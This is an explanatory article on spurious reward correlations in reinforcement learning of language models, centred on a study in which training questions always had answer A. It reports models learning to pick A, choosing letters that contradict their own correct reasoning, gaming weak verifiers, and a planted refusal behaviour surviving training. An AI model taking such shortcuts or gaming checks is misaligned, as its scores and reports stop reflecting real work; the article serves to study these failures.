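# Spurious reward correlations and surface-feature bias in reinforcement learning of language models

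## How reinforcement learning rewards a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores each answer, and an update to the language model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. A spurious reward correlation exists when an incidental property of the training examples predicts the score as accurately as the skill the designers want to teach does. The model can then learn a habit based on that property, even when every score is correct.

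Suppose a team trains a model on maths questions with four options, A to D, and has accidentally made A the correct option every time. Even though the answer key has no mistakes, a model that picks A without reading the question earns the same full marks as one that works out each problem. The team cannot tell from the rising score which of these the model has learned to do. A model that has learned to pick A will then get a question wrong when the answer is C. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created this flaw deliberately in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, and many of their models kept choosing A on test questions with shuffled options.

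### Policies, prompts and rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given a prompt. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, here the question, its four options and some formatting instructions. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. Because sampling is random, eight rollouts for the same question will usually differ, and training depends on this variation. For example, five might end with the right option and three with a wrong one.

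In the standard setup, a language model takes a single action, writing the whole response, and usually gets a single reward for it. This differs from the textbook picture of reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates with a thermostat that starts out acting randomly and learns by repeatedly switching a heater on or off and observing the temperature. A language model also starts with many abilities and habits from pretraining, and reinforcement learning reweights what it already tends to write. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) points out that if a model never samples a correct answer to a question, reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from on that question.

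### Where the reward comes from

For the maths questions, a short program can find the letter the model chose, compare it with the answer key and return 1 or 0. A reward computed by an automatic check like this is a *verifiable reward*. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) follows *Tulu 3* in listing three types: matching an answer against a known solution, running generated code against tests, and checking constraints such as format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of what goes wrong with the checks, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this approach.

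A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers mathematically identical to the reference. A single letter is much easier to check correctly, which is partly why the always-A example is clear and doesn't depend on a faulty check.

Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, along with a judgement of which is better, and train a *reward model* on this preference data. The reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and its output serves as the reward. Many training recipes use both reward models and rule-based checks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based checks for maths, code and logic, and reward models for general requests.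 It trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, with another DeepSeek model, rather than people, judging each pair four times. To keep position and length from influencing the reward, the team randomised which response came first and kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. In its last training stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice. A program could check the answer to every training prompt unambiguously, so the developers avoided the problem of a noisy reward model. Verifiable rewards are rightly considered safer because they are harder to earn with wrong answers. But a model that always answers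 A on questions where A is always correct still earns the reward, because its answers are right.

### One GRPO update

The training method in the always-A experiment is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, typically needs a second network about as large as the policy, whose job is to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO does without that network. It compares several rollouts for the same prompt with one another, and an update goes like this:

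1. The policy samples a group of *G* rollouts for one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, DeepSeek-R1 used 16.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's *advantage*, a measure of how much better the rollout did than the average of its group.
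5. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lower the probability of rollouts with negative advantage.

In symbols, write $r_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ for the mean reward of its group and $\sigma$ for the group's standard deviation. The advantage of rollout $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, five are correct and earn a reward of 1, while three are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29. The five positive values total about 3.87 and the three negative values total about −3.87, so they cancel.

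Mroueh derives a shortcut for this case. If a share *p* of the rollouts is correct, the two advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so whichever outcome is rarer in the group gets the larger push:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
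| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | – |

In the last row, all eight rewards are equal, so every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the group produces no reward-driven update. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only a separate penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the designers use one, still affects the parameters.

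Uniform groups, in which the answers are all correct or all incorrect, are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer each of 37,970 maths prompts eight times before any training. The groups were uniform for 51.4% of the prompts. If the model solves a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts is uniform is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is about 2% when *p* is 0.625 and about 66% when *p* is 0.95.

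Implementations vary. Koyluoglu uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G*, and would change +0.77 and −1.29 to about +0.72 and −1.21. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation at all, because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered wrongly. Without this division, the advantages in the example would be +0.375 and −0.625. They also object that the original GRPO objective averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each rollout. This penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so the policy gradually comes to favour long wrong answers. When they removed both the division by the standard deviation and the averaging over tokens, incorrect responses became substantially shorter. Neither change affects the sign of an advantage, so correct rollouts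 still become more likely and wrong ones less likely.

Clipping and a KL penalty usually limit the size of an update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability beyond a set range around its old value. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a very small KL penalty. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty because they argue that a reward model might become less accurate as the policy changes, but a rule-based check does not.

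When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a correct rollout consists of two lines of arithmetic and the letter A, the arithmetic and the letter get equal credit. Two lines of nonsense in place of the arithmetic would also get the same credit as the letter.

### What the reward leaves unscored

An *outcome reward* depends only on how a response ends. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts it with a *process reward*, which scores intermediate steps. Process rewards carry more information, but they usually come from a learned model, which brings back the errors and opportunities for exploitation that led developers to use automatic checks. Most verifiable rewards for maths therefore score only the outcome. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format, and its designers deliberately put no constraint on the content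 of the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues likewise reward the right tags and the right option. They give no extra reward for sound reasoning, or for choosing the option that the reasoning supports.

An outcome reward gives full marks to any solution with a correct answer, even if the derivation is unsound. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such solutions from a small model trained on outcome rewards and sorted them into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solution "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The "miracle steps" of the title are sudden jumps to the correct result from working that does not lead there. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 competition problem, the model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of problems, but reached it by valid reasoning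 on only 26.7%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) finds that training on answers alone can also improve reasoning. It counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning and the final answer are both correct, and training raised this stricter score at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024. Even so, training can improve reasoning on average and still leave much of it unsound. An answer-only reward plausibly favours sound reasoning when such reasoning reaches correct answers more reliably than the policy's alternatives. That is mostly true of open-ended maths problems, but not of questions where the answer is always A, because choosing A is always correct and careful arithmetic sometimes produces errors.

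### Surface features and confounded rewards

The *intended rule* is the behaviour the designers want the model to learn, which here is to solve the problem and choose the option that matches the result. A *surface feature* is a property of the prompt or response that plays no part in what makes an answer right, such as the position of the correct option, a stray tag in the prompt, or the length of a response. A *surface rule*, or shortcut, such as "always choose A", is a policy that acts on a surface feature.

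A *confounded reward* is correct on every training example, but a surface feature also predicts it across the training set. Confounding is a property of the reward and the training examples together, so nobody can find it by reading the checker's code. If the team shuffles the answer options so that correct answers fall evenly on all four letters, and updates the key to match, the same checker's reward is no longer confounded, and "always choose A" earns a reward on only about one question in four.

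This is how confounding differs from the faults studied in most work on imperfect rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward error as a case where the reward in use disagrees with the ideal reward on a particular output. If the ideal reward requires only that the chosen option be correct, the always-A training set contains no reward errors. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive. By that stricter standard, rewarding a correct A that the model chose without valid reasoning is an error. But few maths rewards apply that standard, and an auditor who checks the key and the reward for each training question individually will find nothing to correct.

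## Why a correct reward can fit more than one behaviour

On the always-A questions, a model that solves every problem and a model that simply picks A both get perfect scores. Three steps explain why a correct reward cannot separate them:

1. Training scores a model's outputs only on the prompts that occur in training. What the model would do on any other prompt has no effect on its reward.
2. On the training prompts, the intended rule and the surface rule choose the same option, which is always A.
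3. Both rules therefore earn the same reward, and adding more questions of the same kind leaves them tied.

In symbols, write $D$ for the distribution of training prompts, $\pi(x)$ for the option that a policy chooses on prompt $x$, and $R(x, a)$ for the reward for choosing option $a$. The policy's expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(x, \pi(x))]$$

If two policies choose the same option on every prompt that $D$ can produce, their expected rewards are equal. This holds for any $R$ that depends only on the chosen option, so the expected rewards would still be equal with a more careful answer key.

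More data usually helps when a model has learned the wrong thing, but here it doesn't. Mishra and colleagues trained on 1,266 questions, and a million more with the answer at A would fit both rules just as well. A held-out validation set drawn from the same source is no better, because both models would score 100% on it too. The two come apart only when the correct answer moves:

| Policy | Reward in training (A always correct) | Reward on a shuffled test set |
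|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 1 | 1 |
| Solver that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.25 |

The same checker produces both columns, and it makes no mistakes in either. On the shuffled questions, it marks "always A" wrong three times out of four, as it should. The flaw is in the training prompts, which never include a question where A is the wrong answer. The middle row matters because real models make arithmetic errors, so "always A" earns them more reward than honest solving on the training prompts.

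This flaw is in one respect easier to find than a faulty checker, because anyone who counts the letters in the answer key will see it. By contrast, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of training, that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting them. But counting letters only helps someone who already suspects the letters, and many other properties of a set of questions could correlate with the right answer.

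### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this argument uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earns the only reward. The designers built the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never played, and a program generates as many different levels as needed, always with the coin at the far right.

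In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

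A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a success rate can mislead. The trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% because the coin is often in its path. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that "get the coin" and "go right" were not the only rules that fitted the training levels. Their training method used two networks, one to choose actions and one to estimate how much reward was still to come. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The estimating network, however, gave its highest values just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced "keep going right" in one network and "reach the wall" in the other, and neither rule involved the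 coin. The always-A questions are similarly ambiguous because A is also the first option. A model might learn "choose the first option" instead, which would only become apparent if somebody changed the labels or their order.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In their account, the problem can arise whenever two settings of a model's parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's *inductive biases*, meaning the kinds of solution that it and its training method tend towards, and on chance events such as the random starting values. They exclude cases where the model can no longer do the intended task, because that is a different problem.

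One of their examples uses a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which the model asked the user for the unknown values in an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 and then evaluated it. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model often asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten samples fitted the rule "always ask something first" as well as they fitted "ask for what you don't know".

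D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a broader version of this problem in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models did about equally well on held-out data, but their results differed on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours.

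Mishra and colleagues describe their always-A result as goal misgeneralization, but "goal" overstates a habit of picking the first letter. "Underspecification" is safer here because it describes the training set without attributing any aim to the model.

### When position only partly predicts the answer

Few developers would knowingly train on questions whose answer is always A, but milder imbalances are common, especially now that language models write many of the questions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked six models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions, and none did. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B. In *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a synthetic question set on Vietnamese traditional medicine, B is correct 50.3% of the time and D only 7.2%. *Do Large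 Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to put the correct answer at A when writing mathematics questions, so the imbalance towards A in the running example could also arise by accident.

A simple calculation shows why a partial correlation can still matter. It is an illustration, and its values for the model's knowledge are invented. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and the correct answer is A with frequency $c$, whether or not the model knows it. If the model answers what it knows and guesses A on the rest, its expected reward is

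$$k + (1-k)\,c$$

If it guesses at random among four options instead, it earns

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

With $k = 0.6$ and $c = 0.4$, guessing A earns 0.76 and guessing at random earns 0.70. Position pays, even though "always A" alone would earn a miserable 0.40. The same calculation works for any favoured letter, so it can take the imbalances that researchers have measured:

| How often the favoured letter is correct | Where the figure comes from | Reward when guessing that letter | Gain over random guessing |
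|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Even spread | 0.70 | 0 |
| 40% | Hypothetical | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 50.3% | *VietMed-MCQ*, letter B | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 54.6% | GPT-OSS-120B, letter C | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 100% | Always-A training set | 1.00 | 0.30 |

On four-option questions, guessing A instead of guessing at random raises the expected reward by $(1-k)(c - 1/4)$, where $k$ is the share of questions the model can solve and $c$ is the share of the remaining questions whose answer is A. This gain shrinks as the model learns to solve more questions, and it is zero if the model can solve them all. When $c$ is above 1/4, a model that guesses A also gains less from learning. Learning to solve one more question raises its expected reward on that question from $c$ to 1. If $c$ is 0.4, that is a gain of 0.6, compared with 0.75 for a model that guesses at random. If A is always correct, learning mathematics adds no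 reward.

The habit is harmless only if the model has no idea about the questions on which it guesses, in which case both ways of guessing earn 0.70 on a shuffled test set. In practice, a model may be fairly sure of an answer or torn between two. Suppose the content of a question gives C a 50% chance of being right, A 40%, and B and D 5% each. In a training set where A is correct 40% of the time and each other letter 20%, combining the content with the letter frequencies raises A's chance to about 57% and lowers C's to about 36%. Choosing A is therefore better in training, but on shuffled questions A is right only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for C.

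D'Amour and colleagues call a failure *structural* when a model has to use a misleading feature to get the best possible score on the training distribution. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The tie between a perfect solver and "always A" is different, because the perfect solver can ignore position without losing reward. D'Amour and colleagues expect models with a structural flaw to show the same defect whatever the random seed, whereas models from an underspecified pipeline should vary. Real models on the always-A questions seem to fall between the two. They make mistakes, so the shortcut earns them a little more reward, but Mishra and colleagues saw the strength and timing of the shift vary between seeds.

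*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can also produce a policy that follows a proxy goal when the proxy is nearly perfectly correlated with the true goal. The paper calls a training situation *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. For the proxy "choose A", a question whose answer is A is non-distinguishing. Suppose distinguishing situations make up a share α of training, and training stops somewhere within ε of the best possible reward, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training could stop on a policy that follows the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. For example, if A is correct on 99% of questions, "always A" earns 0.99, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the maximum could stop on that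 policy.

The theorem establishes only a possibility, and rare counterexamples can help more than it might suggest. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved their agents' behaviour. In a maze game, however, they varied the reward's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

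### Whether identical behaviour in training is good enough

If two rules behave identically in training, it doesn't matter which one the model has learned as long as every later question also has its answer at A. But deployment changes things that happened to stay constant in training, and developers don't have a complete list of those things. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user liked to meet friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user prefers" led to the same bookings until the pandemic began.

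*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in a small experiment with questions that are identical apart from a label. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice science questions correctly if the prompt starts with "Distribution: A", and refuses if it starts with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers.

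The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. A developer who tested only with label A would have seen the model recover its old ability, because Alice and an ordinary competent model behave the same way on those questions. The researchers planted the refusals, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur naturally. It does show that a reward for correct answers can turn a model that sometimes answers into one that always refuses, on questions it can still solve.

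Azarbal and co-authors report that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can make a model more inclined to exploit flaws in its reward, even when the training and test prompts come from the same distribution. They used a form of context distillation, in which a model generates responses under one prompt and is then trained on them under another. This differs considerably from an ordinary GRPO run, but the result is still a reason not to treat a correct final answer as a full description of what training reinforces.

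### Whether capable models default to the intended rule

One might hope that a strong model will go on doing the mathematics because it already knows how. The tie in the reward allows this, and a result from Barzdukas and colleagues supports it. They analysed an idealised form of training that only changes the weights on a fixed collection of policies. They proved that if several policies tie for the highest reward while others earn less, a tied policy that starts with more weight gains weight relative to those tied with it. A model that solves nearly every problem from the outset starts with more weight on "solve it" than on "always A". Switching to "always A" would also add little reward, since the shortcut helps only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong.

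The evidence so far is mixed on whether real models behave like this. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy on shuffled questions after always-A training, but Llama 3.1-8B did not. Without the biased training, Llama got 82% of the shuffled questions right and chose A on 26% of them. After the biased training, it got 31% right and chose A on 94%. Llama's ability to do most of the mathematics at the start therefore did not prevent it from learning to favour A. The researchers concluded that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

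Langosco and colleagues argued that the conditions for goal misgeneralization are weak enough to hold in almost any realistic problem, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases. They expected agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or provide reward more often than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows only that either rule is possible and does not predict which one training will produce.

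Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since tried to make such predictions in a setting much simpler than a language model. They trained agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then had them choose between pairs of other objects. Across more than 100 training sequences, shape usually guided the agents' choices more than colour did. Features of an early goal continued to attract agents after later training on a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new ones. In the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, colour mattered more than shape. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Because the preferred feature differed even between two maze games, saying that "the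 model will pick up the more natural feature" does little to predict which feature that will be.

Greater ability can also make this problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is systematically off, a better world model lets the agent pursue the wrong thing more competently. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), language models trained with verifiable rewards took more shortcuts as tasks became harder and as the models had more computation for answering. However, the checker in that study was too weak to reject these shortcuts, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when the reward is correct.

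### Wrong rewards, lucky guesses and older preferences

A team that finds its model choosing A too often might suspect several other causes, each of which needs a different fix. The most familiar is a reward that is simply wrong. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response, but not on correctness. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. Responses grew until they reached a limit of 256 tokens, which may have cut off the answer because it was supposed to come last, so the model may not have learned to avoid answering. The experiment used a single random seed.

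Applying the training reward to the bad behaviour distinguishes a wrong reward from a confounded one. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model exploiting a badly specified reward still scores highly on it, whereas a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model is an example of the first case, since its reward rose throughout training while its accuracy did not improve. In the second case, a model that always chooses A scores only 0.25 on its own checker once the options are shuffled. If the checker were broken and rewarded every A regardless of the key, the model would still score 1 on the shuffled set. Shuffling the options in the training questions fixes the confounded reward but not a broken checker, just as a wider range of legal questions would not have helped the legal model.

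In practice, goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If harmful requests were rare in training, this could be goal misgeneralization, because the goal "be informative" would have matched the intended goal on ordinary requests. But the people who compared responses were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two problems can also occur together.

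Lucky guesses, which an answer-only reward pays in full, are another possible culprit. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the probability of a reward into a part that comes with correct reasoning and a part that comes with flawed reasoning:

$$\Pr[\text{reward}] = \Pr[\text{right option, sound reasoning}] + \Pr[\text{right option, flawed reasoning}]$$

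They call the second term the probability of a *spurious reward*. It depends partly on the number of options and partly on how easily a model can dismiss the wrong ones. Qwen2-7B, trained on two-option questions, scored 46.98% on a ten-option test when the wrong option in training was tempting and 39.87% when it was weak. Random guessing would have been right half the time during training in both cases, so the number of options alone does not explain the difference.

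Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, followed such guesses into the training update. If a model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability $r$, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $g$, its chance of success is

$$r + (1-r)\,g$$

With four options and random guessing, $g$ is 1/4. If a model reasons its way to the answer on 20% of attempts and guesses on the rest, correct guesses add another 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, so half of its rewarded answers are lucky. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.87 even if it was a guess, although random guessing alone would produce four correct answers on average.

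This formula has the same form as the earlier calculation for partial correlations, with $r$ in place of $k$ and $g$ in place of $c$. If the options are shuffled in training, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time whichever letter the model picks, so the model can still raise its reward by learning to solve more questions. Confounding raises the success rate of one particular guess. When A is always correct, $g$ is 1 for a model that guesses A, and its chance of success is 1 however rarely it reasons correctly. Shuffling the options therefore removes the confounding, but some guesses will still be correct by luck.

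Finally, the model may have favoured one answer position before training began. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found such preferences in many models, although larger models were less affected, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias in almost all of them. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific papers chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22 on 50 questions whose correct answers were probably spread about evenly. Its accuracy of 84% did not reveal the skew, and its developers could not tell from a single ordering of the options whether the system favoured the letter D or the last place on the list.

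Measuring the option-A rate before training can show whether a model already preferred A, but a better check is to train a second copy of the model on the same questions with the options shuffled. Mishra and colleagues did this. Their two training sets differed only in the position of the correct answer, so a preference the model already had should show up in both copies. In susceptible models, the high option-A rate appeared only during the biased training. An existing preference could still make a model learn one surface rule faster than another. For instance, a model that already leans towards D might learn "always D" more quickly than "always A" if its training questions rewarded D instead of A.

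## The experiment in which the correct answer is always option A

Mishra and colleagues trained two copies of each model, one on the always-A questions and the other on the same questions with the correct answers spread over all four letters. They then tested both copies on the same set of new questions, with the options shuffled.

### Questions, stages and rewards

The questions came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. The researchers turned each problem into a four-option question by adding three plausible wrong numbers, because implausible ones would have let a model find the answer by elimination. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also converted GSM8K into four-option questions and compared two ways of choosing the wrong options. When they were actual mistakes made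 by language models, models' scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their scores on the original open-ended problems. The correlation fell to about 0.7 when the wrong options were random numbers near the correct answer.

Mishra and colleagues used 1,266 questions for training and 135 for testing. They trained models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, with three random seeds. The number at the end of a model's name is its size, so Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters.

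The GRPO training had three stages. In the first, the model answered with only a letter. Written reasoning was introduced only after that stage. The reward depended only on the format of the response and the chosen letter.

Instead of changing all of a model's parameters, the researchers trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each of the model's original weight matrices $W$ as it is and adds a correction:

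$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices, the only parts that training changes. (This $A$ is unrelated to option A.) For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The experiment is informative about ordinary training only if such a small adapter can learn more than crude rules. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives good reason to think it can. In its reinforcement learning experiments on maths problems, LoRA did as well as training all the parameters, even at rank 1. It explains this by the small amount of information in a reward, about one bit per rollout. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provides about 320,000 bits, whereas a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. However, those experiments compared rewards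 and maths scores, not which of two equally rewarded rules a model learns, so the adapters could still have influenced that.

### Results on shuffled questions

The effect on two of the models was drastic:

| Model | Accuracy without biased training | Accuracy after biased training | Option-A rate without biased training | Option-A rate after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
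| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A on nearly all of the questions. Its accuracy of 26% is about what random guessing would give, but random guessing would produce A only about a quarter of the time. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a failure of measurement. The test score now mostly reflects how often A is correct, so it is little evidence of whether the model has lost mathematical ability.

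Llama's low accuracy is almost entirely a result of how often it chose A. If A is correct on 25% of the test questions, a model that chooses A 94% of the time can score at most 31%, by getting those 25% right along with the 6% where it chooses another letter. Llama scored 31%, which suggests that it was nearly always right when it chose another letter.

These changes are far too large to be explained by the small size of the test, which has 135 questions. By a rough calculation that is not in the study, chance in the selection of questions could move a score of 67% by about 8 percentage points in either direction, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 41 points. Small differences between models or seeds are much less reliable.

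Biased training often pushed the option-A rate above 90% in the smaller models but had less effect on the larger Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on shuffled validation questions, measured throughout training, fell at different times and by different amounts across the three seeds, which are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

In one question from the study, the first of three juice boxes costs $4, the second costs $5 more than the first, and the third costs $7 more than the first. The task is to find how much more the third costs than the second. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that the second and third cost $9 and $11, a difference of $2, which was option D. It then answered A, which was $3.

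This is *reasoning-answer decoupling*, in which the written reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a different option. The model chose the letter after it had written the correct number, so an arithmetic error cannot explain the choice. The model could evidently still solve the problem, but the biased training had changed how it used the solution.

Decoupling helps to separate two kinds of damage that can produce the same test score. A model that has lost its mathematical ability and a model that ignores its own correct working may both score 26%. The option-A rate shows that a model is favouring a position, but somebody has to read the reasoning to tell whether the model could have found the right answer.

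Mishra and colleagues measured decoupling in two ways. A program extracted a number from the reasoning and compared it with the correct answer, and a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, judged the reasoning. For the biased Qwen2.5-3B, the decoupling rate was 0.193 with the program and 0.659 with the judge, so whether decoupling is a fairly common lapse or the model's usual behavior depends on the measure.

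### Why the two measures disagree

The program probably misses cases. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based checkers for maths almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Finding the result of a chain of reasoning is harder, because the chain contains many numbers. The juice-box solution includes 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11 as well as 2, and a program that picked out 11 would record the reasoning as wrong.

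The judge probably errs in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi report that model judges tend to be lenient, though not all are. On a set of competition maths problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of the incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A judge that reads a whole solution might also give credit for a sound method even if the last step is missing or wrong.

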